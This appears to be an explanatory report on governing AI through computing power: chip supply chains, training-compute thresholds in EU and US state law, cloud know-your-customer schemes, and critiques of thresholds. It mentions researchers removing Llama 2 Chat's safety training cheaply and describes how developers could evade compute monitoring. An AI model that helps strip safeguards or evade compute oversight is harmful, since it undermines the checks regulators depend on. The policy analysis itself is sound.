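# Governing AI through computing power: the allocation of chips and the measurement of compute

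## Computing power, AI chips and the points at which governments can act

Compute governance means using computing power to control artificial intelligence. Developers train and run AI systems on specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, so a government that can count those chips, decide who receives them or limit what their owners do with them has some control over AI development. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, the European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and a number of countries pay for computing time for researchers outside the big companies.

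### Why training takes so many chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is in practice a very large set of numbers ("weights") that training gradually adjusts to improve the model's outputs. The adjustments consist of multiplications and additions on big grids of numbers (matrices), and a training run repeats them across very large amounts of text, images or other data. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for this arithmetic. The usual reference point is the H100 from the American designer Nvidia. Google designs its own line, the TPU.

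Developers keep using more compute because doing so has improved their models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on its training task falls fairly smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that compute for notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. The amount of compute a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more money on more chips.

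The chips in a training cluster also have to work as one machine. Each holds part of the model or part of the data and constantly exchanges results with the others, so the links between them must be very fast. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Running a finished model ("inference") takes far fewer chips per copy, perhaps a few dozen by the estimate of Sastry and colleagues, but a popular service runs many copies.

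### Amounts, speeds and stocks

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A count of FLOP measures an amount of arithmetic, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed. A stock of chips has a combined top speed, but the amount of arithmetic it performs depends on how long the chips run and how much of that speed they use.

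US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and owners to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. A single H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in ordinary training, so it would need 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years. Finishing in twelve days would take about 100,000 H100s.

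That calculation assumes that every chip runs at its peak speed, which never happens. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. At 40% utilisation, for example, twelve days become 29. Precision is the number of bits that the chip uses for each number in a calculation, typically 16, 8 or 4. Most chips do more operations per second at lower precision, so a peak speed is close to meaningless unless the precision is stated.

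Two units are meant to make different chips comparable. Total processing performance (TPP), used in US export controls, is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation. H100-equivalents express a stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. The research organisation Epoch AI uses each chip's highest 8-bit speed for this conversion, and cautions that a chip's real usefulness depends on the workload.

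Measured growth in computing capacity can depend heavily on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity measured in electrical power grew a bit more than ninefold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents, the same fleet grew roughly seventeenfold, from about 103,000 to 1.7 million. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so an inspector who tracked only electrical power would have missed almost half of the growth.

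Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. The second figure is considerably less certain because it assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold.

### From the lithography machine to the AI developer

Making an AI chip starts with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that produce it, as RTÉ reported in *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026). EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without it, but much less efficiently.

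The machines go to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC dominates this stage. It took a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which draws on the market researcher TrendForce. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives the runners-up: South Korea's Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Those shares cover every kind of chip, down to power-management parts for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's hold on AI chips. Back in 2020 it already had about 90% of contract production at the most advanced process generations, by the figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. The newer generations now dominate its business too: Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump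 after profit rises 68.7%* puts processes of 7 nanometres and below at 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. (The nanometre labels are names for generations of technology and no longer describe the physical size of anything in particular.)

AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with very wide connections to the processor, so that the processor does not sit waiting for data. Three firms make essentially all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives rounded shares of 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron in the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so the ranking of the three firms is less settled than their number. CXMT, a Chinese company, has grown from 4% to 10% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory on which HBM is based, but Counterpoint does not list it as an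 HBM supplier.

Packaging then joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit. This step used to be routine, but it is demanding for AI chips. TSMC does much of it, so the company controls a second bottleneck in addition to chip fabrication.

Most firms that design AI chips own no foundries. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Meta and Microsoft also design their own chips, in far smaller numbers. The market share of more than 90% that older accounts often give Nvidia covers data-centre graphics processors and excludes custom chips such as Google's. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs alone provide as much computing power as almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, about a fifth of the total sold by the end of 2025.

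A few companies buy most finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also notes that, according to Nvidia's disclosures, the chipmaker's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

Owning chips and using them are different things, however. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent it from cloud companies. Google, conversely, owns far more than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use, because it rents much of its stock to other firms or puts it to other work, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading American developers, in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, are these:

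| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, under 40% of the 16 million chips thought to be running. The rest are used to recommend videos, serve cloud customers and run smaller companies' models. The supply chain is concentrated at the top, where one firm makes the lithography machines and another dominates fabrication, but at the bottom, five owners' chips serve many tenants. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States each host a stage that the others cannot easily replace, and none can control the whole chain alone.

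### Regulating the run and regulating the chip

Governments can regulate training runs through compute thresholds, or hardware through chip controls. The two apply to different parties and fail in different ways, although people often treat them as versions of the same policy.

Rules on training runs apply to the developer and impose extra obligations when a model's training compute exceeds a threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The American executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Officials can apply such rules without knowing where the chips are, but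 they rely on the developer to count operations honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found no independent technical means of checking the reported figures in any of them.

A rule on chips binds whoever sells, exports or owns them. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that writes and enforces export controls, has restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance levels and of the equipment for making them. To enforce these controls, BIS needs to know where a chip goes after the sale and who uses it, but not how many operations (FLOP) it performs. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to find this out. A restricted buyer may get chips through a third country, or rent chips located elsewhere and use them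 over a network, which is known as remote access.

A developer with legal chips can evade a rule on training runs, for example by splitting the training into pieces that each fall below the compute threshold. Smugglers can also evade chip controls without starting a reportable run.

The two approaches can be combined at the data centre, because officials who know a cluster's speed can work out which training runs it could finish in a given time, as in the twelve-day calculation above. This was presumably the reason for requesting reports on clusters as well as runs. But a big cluster does not prove that a big run took place, because clusters have many other uses. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and development, and that most of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather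 than final training runs.

### What governments can do with the lever

Sastry and colleagues group the ways governments could use compute to govern AI into visibility, allocation and enforcement. They argue that hardware suits all three because it can be detected and measured, governments can deny access to it, and it comes from few suppliers.

Visibility means finding out who is building and running advanced AI. Reporting rules and know-your-customer checks serve this purpose, and an international register of chips would too. Know-your-customer checks require a cloud company to establish who its customers are, who owns them and what they want the chips for. Cloud companies already record much of the relevant information, such as chip types, hours and network layouts, for billing. They can also learn something from the pattern of use without reading a customer's data. Heim, Anderljung and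 colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that a cluster serving the public needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster mostly reads locally stored data. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs under cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against a customer who is trying to disguise the work.

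Allocation means changing who has computing power and what it is used for. Governments can provide access, as the United States, Britain and the EU have done through public computing schemes for researchers, or deny it, as with export controls. Heim and colleagues also raise the possibility of a government reserve of compute, which officials could release or hold back to influence the overall pace of AI progress. Allocation has the most effect when supply is short, as it is now. AI orders have filled TSMC's lines for 3- and 5-nanometre chips, so for the moment a chip that goes to one buyer leaves another without.

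Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule, or making the rule physically difficult to break. In the simplest case, a cloud company cuts off a customer. More ambitious methods rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or server that report on its use or limit it. One proposed chip could form fast connections with only a small number of others, which would make it useful for modest work but poor for large training runs. Another mechanism would require several parties to approve a very large run cryptographically before it could start, much as some nuclear weapons need a code from a higher authority. Neither mechanism is commercially available. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and judged the ones that an international treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof operation counters on the chip, to be among the least mature.

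The categories overlap in practice. A government that withholds chips from a company for breaking a safety rule is both allocating and enforcing, and it first needs visibility to detect the breach. Visibility also takes the fewest resources of the three, which may be why reporting duties came early.

Views on how far governments should go in controlling compute fall into roughly four groups. Some researchers hold that compute is the best means governments have of governing AI. Critics think it is the wrong target, because harm depends on what a model can do and what people do with it. Supporters of export licensing regard advanced chips as a strategic good and want the state to decide which countries and companies receive them. Advocates of hard limits want an international agreement to cap compute. These groups disagree about facts as well as values. They dispute whether anyone can consistently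 measure the compute used in a training run, compare different chips on a common scale, or track a chip after it is sold. They also dispute whether training compute still indicates what a model can do, and whether deciding who gets the chips changes who can build advanced AI.

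## The case that compute is the most governable input to AI

Developing an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people, and a government that wants to influence that development must be able to govern at least one of them. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the most governable of the four. Their claim is about feasibility, and the 19 co-authors say they disagree about which of the policies they describe, if any, would be desirable.

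The argument rests on two premises, that compute matters and that governments can control it. Sastry and colleagues support the first with the scaling laws and the history of the field. They cite the AI pioneer Rich Sutton, who observed in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that simple methods able to use more computation have tended to beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. They also note that the first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had either a lot of compute or large grants from organisations that did.

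For the second premise they compare compute with the other inputs. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A chip is a physical object with a limited speed, and while one customer is using it nobody else can. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the trained model that comes out, on four properties:

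| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they compare compute with the other inputs. Compute could rank highest in every row and still be too hard to govern, so it matters what each "high" means in practice.

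### What the four properties have to mean

For compute to be detectable, a government must be able to find the sites capable of a very large training run. These sites are easier to find because they can cover the area of several football fields, need permits and a large power supply, and can cost billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. An owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial building, although nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer at the time of their paper. A more ordinary difficulty is that most large data centres hold general-purpose servers, and satellite images don't show which chips are inside or what they are doing. Sites would also be much harder to find if developers learned to split a training run efficiently among many small ones.

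Compute is excludable in the narrow sense that an owner can refuse to sell a chip or can switch it off, and a cloud company can close an account. For a policy of exclusion to work, a buyer whom one supplier turns away must also be unable to find an equivalent chip elsewhere or get the finished model by another route. Keeping the finished model from the buyer is harder, because thieves can copy a model's weights, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and running a copy takes few chips. Denying someone compute is therefore a much better way to stop them from training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) than to stop them from using one.

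Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is roughly true of hardware, since an inspector can count the chips in a building and look up their speed, memory and connections. Nobody has a comparable way to count talent (citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers). But Sastry and colleagues concede that the methods for measuring the compute that went into a particular model are not fully standardised, and Ansari found that regulators still accept the developer's figure without verifying it. A rule on training runs needs that figure, so it relies on a less secure measurement than a rule on chips does.

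Supply chain concentration gives a government leverage over thousands of buyers through a handful of suppliers. It also makes an international register of chips conceivable, since hardly anyone could build a factory to make unregistered chips near the state of the art. The leverage lasts only if the countries that host the suppliers cooperate, or at least don't undercut one another, and new suppliers are slow to appear. Using the leverage encourages new suppliers, because a country cut off from chips has a strong reason to fund its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues think building one would be extremely difficult but possible over time.

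Sastry and colleagues expect AI to face rules on use, as most industries do, but doubt that these would be enough for the most severe risks. Regulators could not find every copy of a model that runs on modest hardware, least of all a stolen copy. Even a small deployment can have large effects, because if a model helps someone design a pathogen, the design can spread even if few people ever used the model. Training a frontier model is easier to oversee because it happens at a few large sites before any copies exist. Sastry and colleagues compare it to uranium enrichment, a slow and expensive step that governments can monitor. They call the analogy imperfect because a capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium.

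### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is currently the best metric for identifying the general-purpose models that regulators should examine more closely. They do not present it as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it is connected to risk only through a chain of loose correlations. More training compute goes with lower loss, meaning less error on the training task. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. But some abilities appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, and performance on a few tasks has got worse with scale before getting better. Risk also depends on much besides capability, including who wants to misuse a model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well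 institutions cope with emergencies.

They still favour training compute because it has other advantages. It is easy to calculate from either the model's specifications or records of hardware use. An outside party such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, they estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. Developers also know the figure early because they plan such expensive runs in advance.

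The alternatives to compute are weakest on timing. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but they can't be run until a model exists, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute to sort models first, then capability tests to decide which safety measures a developer must keep in place. Because compute is a crude metric, it should trigger duties that are fairly light and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government and assessing risks. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, can also start at the compute threshold, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Regulators already use simple thresholds this way in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU's Digital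 Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

A crude compute threshold does little harm when it catches a harmless model, because the developer only has to do some extra testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because a model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and leave them partly to other rules.

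Heim and Koessler also claim that the threshold is hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. This is probably the weakest part of their case. It holds for a fixed architecture and training algorithm, but a developer trying to stay under a threshold would change its methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute when the model runs. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms as natural progress, not evasion. That description is fair, but it does not help a regulator whose threshold no longer covers the right models. The researcher Sara Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk in 2024, and they reply that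 she overlooks the limited role they give it.

### Compute thresholds in law

| Instrument | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Rebuttable presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations of training compute | Transparency and incident-reporting duties, with more for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
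| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations of training compute | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for models (10^23 for mainly biological data); 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer may argue that it does not. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, because of its advanced capabilities. Designation can cover models that the threshold misses, but only if officials already know about them.

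California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI rules and compliance cases. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the final version of New York's act, signed on 27 March 2026, adopted California's two thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a large one, which must publish a safety framework. The revenue test explicitly limits the heavier duties to large companies, which Heim and Koessler hoped the compute threshold would do by itself. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross 10^26, and only their lower revenue will exempt them from those duties.

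New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days. New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time and also requires independent audits. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that New York's compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run.

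Most of these duties fit the idea of a first filter, since they require information and assessment and do not forbid a model outright. Heim and Koessler judged the European law and the American order to be largely in line with their advice. The order was the only one of the four with a hardware threshold, which covered clusters in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. After it was revoked, no hardware rule accompanied the thresholds in the table. Those thresholds also exclude inference, as *Beyond Training* points out, so the compute a developer uses to run a finished model does not count towards them.

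### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Since many developers rent their chips, the owner of the data centre can check what they report. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government adapt a method used in banking. Cloud companies would verify the identity of any customer seeking more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile written by the government. Officials could order them to refuse some of these customers. The threshold would be a total number of operations, which cloud companies can work out from the chip-hours they bill, and the government would reassess it periodically.

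The scheme is appealing partly because a cloud company can withdraw rented compute at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after shipping it abroad. Egan and Heim started with remote access, which the US export controls of October 2022 had left open to Chinese customers, but they also intended the scheme to support domestic safety rules.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops the proposal further. It proposes that cloud companies secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules, much as airlines already check passengers' identities and deny boarding. Executive Order 14110 had required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their very large training runs. The paper would extend these checks to domestic developers, whose reports to the government nobody could confirm.

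A cloud company can calculate an upper limit on the computation a customer has performed by multiplying the chip-hours it billed, which the customer can hardly falsify, by the speed of the chips. At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 34% utilisation, about 38,000 H100s would need 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. (Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 chips for the same period and utilisation, which seems too high for the H100's rated speed.) The company can therefore rule out a run of this size on its chips by any customer who has never rented close to that much, but it can't tell from the bills alone whether a customer who has rented that much trained one large model, trained twenty small ones, or served a chatbot to the public.

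To tell these apart, the company needs technical data such as power draw, traffic between machines and how busy the chips are. Many companies already collect this data to keep their equipment working. A large training run tends to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among them. The company normally doesn't see the customer's code or training data. Some newer chips have protected areas that might let a customer prove a single fact about a job, such as which data it used, without revealing the rest, but these methods are unproven in commercial service.

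The often-quoted 95% accuracy for automatic classification comes from research on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which records more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Heim and colleagues give several reasons not to expect that accuracy in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than real customers' would be. Such studies also cover few hardware configurations. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when an error means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. If the same rate applied to harmless jobs, 1,000 of them would produce about 50 false reports.

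No one in these tests tried to hide what they were doing. A customer who wanted to could add noise to its chip use or divide the work among several accounts and cloud companies, as money launderers split a large payment to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Heim and colleagues think that disguising a job would usually slow it down. They suggest that companies watch the rate of use as well as the total, so that a customer doing one part of a larger run would still stand out, but this requires the companies to share what they see. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classification that withstands such evasion as an unsolved problem.

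The scheme is also weakest where a developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do. Both papers' proposals would cover in-house computing, and Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape by calling its use internal, but the company would still be reporting on itself. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a cloud company can provide a second set of figures, though it may also be an investor or a close partner with little wish to report a major customer.

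### What the proponents concede

Sastry and colleagues discuss at length the harm that compute governance could do. Monitoring computation can reveal private information about people and companies. A regulator that collected reports from every leading developer would know how much each is investing and how far along it is, so spies would find its files unusually attractive. Even an official who left for a job at a competitor could take valuable knowledge with them.

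Another concern is that governing compute could concentrate power. A regulator with authority over large amounts of compute controls an increasingly important economic resource, and companies may try to capture the regulator and turn the rules against their competitors. The stronger mechanisms make this worse. Hackers could abuse a switch that disables chips remotely, and if several parties have to approve each large training run, each gains a veto over technical progress.

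A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Better chips reduce the price of computation, so the threshold gradually covers cheaper models and more developers. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance, so more capable models fall below it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, outperformed people at its task with fewer than 10^23 operations. Researchers also removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published, with one graphics processor and $200, which no plausible compute threshold would catch. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models at any given time will still need enormous amounts of compute as long as scaling keeps paying off. On this argument, governing compute can help regulators oversee the most capable models, but it can't keep any particular capability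 out of reach for long.

Their first safeguard is to exclude consumer hardware and chips not designed for AI from regulation. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They would also limit what regulators may collect, build in privacy technology where it works, and reserve preventive controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They say laws should provide for judicial review, public reports and whistleblower protection, and officials should review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. Because training compute for notable models doubles every six months, a year's delay would let the largest runs grow fourfold relative to the threshold.

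Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that if governments follow the first safeguard and leave small-scale computing alone, dangerous capabilities will in time become available on hardware that nobody oversees. They recommend that society use the more powerful, governable compute in the meantime to develop defences against these capabilities.

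## The case that compute is the wrong thing to regulate

Even defenders of compute thresholds call training compute a crude proxy for risk. Critics think it is too crude to sort models by risk at all, and getting cruder. The best-known statement of this view is Hooker's (2024) *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She wrote it as head of Cohere For AI, part of the model developer Cohere, whose *The Limits of Thresholds* turned the essay into advice for policymakers.

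The critics mainly object to rules on training runs. Most of their objections don't apply to export controls on chips, which don't depend on anyone's count of operations. Know-your-customer rules are more vulnerable to these objections. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made data centres check a customer only if it used enough compute to train a model the bill covered. A threshold that picked out the wrong models would therefore also have led data centres to check the wrong customers.

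### Hooker's argument

A compute threshold protects the public only if the models above it are generally more dangerous than the models below it. Hooker argues that this depends on how compute relates to performance, which keeps changing because cleaner data, better training methods and new architectures all get more out of the same compute. No one can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, either. Legislators therefore had no scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and either threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. Once legal duties depend on the number of operations, developers also have a reason to keep it low, which would be easy because the rules she examined left so much undefined.

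Her evidence for the changing relation comes largely from small models that outperform big ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (or weights), outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best entries with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average score of 39% to 77% in two years.

But a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a big one trained on little. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024), which also criticizes thresholds, lists estimates of 6.3 × 10^24 operations for Llama-3-70B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B, although Falcon has more than twice as many parameters. So part of Hooker's evidence is against parameter thresholds, not compute thresholds. Defenders of compute thresholds also focus on the largest training runs, where they think the danger is. In the days of GPT-4,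 Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepted that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but replied that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws forecast a model's error, not its particular abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic. A regulator worried that a model could help someone develop pathogens would need a forecast for that ability. Heim and Koessler would answer that a compute threshold used as a first filter needs no such forecast, because further review will clear any harmless models it catches. But dangerous models below the threshold would not receive that review.

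Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences had both problems within months. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, had used six times the threshold amount of compute by the time Hooker wrote, but it did not look clearly riskier than its predecessors. Galactica-120B could also work with biological sequences, but it probably fell outside the rule because they were only a minor part of its training data. A developer who kept biological sequences below half of the training data would have faced only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

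Hooker objected in July 2024 that no deployed model met the general American threshold, so it regulated only hypothetical future models. The worry now is that compute thresholds will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, with the number rising faster each year. Regulators could end up spending their time on models well behind the frontier.

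She would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes each year. Regulators would rank that year's models on an index of several measures, including compute and benchmarks for the specific risks that worry them, and examine the top 5% to 10%. They could compare biological models only with other biological models. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so the line moves as incomes change.

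Regulating only the models that score in the top tenth on an index would keep regulators focused on the current leaders. But a developer planning a training run could not know whether the finished model would fall in that group, and much of the index can be measured only on a finished model. A company could also shift the cut-off by releasing many weak models. To rank models, regulators would need data on every model, including those from small developers that a fixed threshold would exempt.

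### Small models and the data they use

California's governor made a similar case when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

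Gupta and colleagues compare a specialised model with a larger general one on image segmentation, which means outlining the objects in a picture. Its uses range from assessing earthquake damage to choosing military targets. UniLSeg, a specialised model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, a general model for images and text with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4. This shows that a specialised model can beat a general one at the task it was built for, but it is weak evidence about the risks that thresholds are meant to address. Those risks come mostly from models that can do many things, including some that nobody trained them to do.

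Their more interesting claim is that the risk lies in the combination of a model and its data. A model trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons, however large it was. Adding harmless data doesn't dilute harmful data, because models memorise unusual items more readily than typical ones. A model can also get information after training, from a user's prompt or by searching a database. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to use retrieved documents, and it answered questions better than the much stronger GPT-3.5.

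Gupta and colleagues therefore want developers to filter and document their training data, and governments to apply existing laws on personal information, child abuse material and classified documents. These rules could take effect before a developer spends anything on training, which is an advantage over testing finished models. But datasets contain billions or trillions of items, automatic filters make mistakes, and a user can supply the missing material later. The paper also describes how a model might combine two harmless textbooks into instructions that neither contains, which filtering does little to prevent. The duty to filter would also fall on everyone who trains a model, whereas a high compute threshold affects only a few companies.

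Heim and Koessler would leave small specialised models largely to other rules, and they think most AI rules should not depend on compute, so the two sides are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest.

### Capability that comes after training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and tends to do better with more time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan treat its release as the turning point for compute thresholds. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. Part of its ability came from compute used while answering, which training thresholds do not count.

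No legal threshold has since been extended to inference. To illustrate how much this omission could matter, *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model could make many attempts at each problem.

Caputo (2025) explains that regulators stand to lose a way to roughly predict how capable a model will be. They could do this by following the resources going into a training run while progress came from ever larger pretraining runs (the main stage of training, on a huge body of text). Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, and they left later fine-tuning out of the compute count partly because it usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Within months, o1 had made the later stages of training much more important.

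Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a rule based only on the properties of individual models misses some risks. Hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large one. A company might also lose a valuable algorithm to a foreign spy, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run a model internally on the financial markets.

*Beyond Training* still treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen. A threshold for inference compute would be harder to set because the total depends on how many people use a model and how long they let it run, which nobody knows before release.

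### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The obvious alternative is to regulate models that turn out to have dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act already leaves some room for this, because it lets officials classify models by benchmarks and other indicators as well as by compute. A developer could try to stay below the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by using a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that this might not work, because officials could classify the student using those other indicators.

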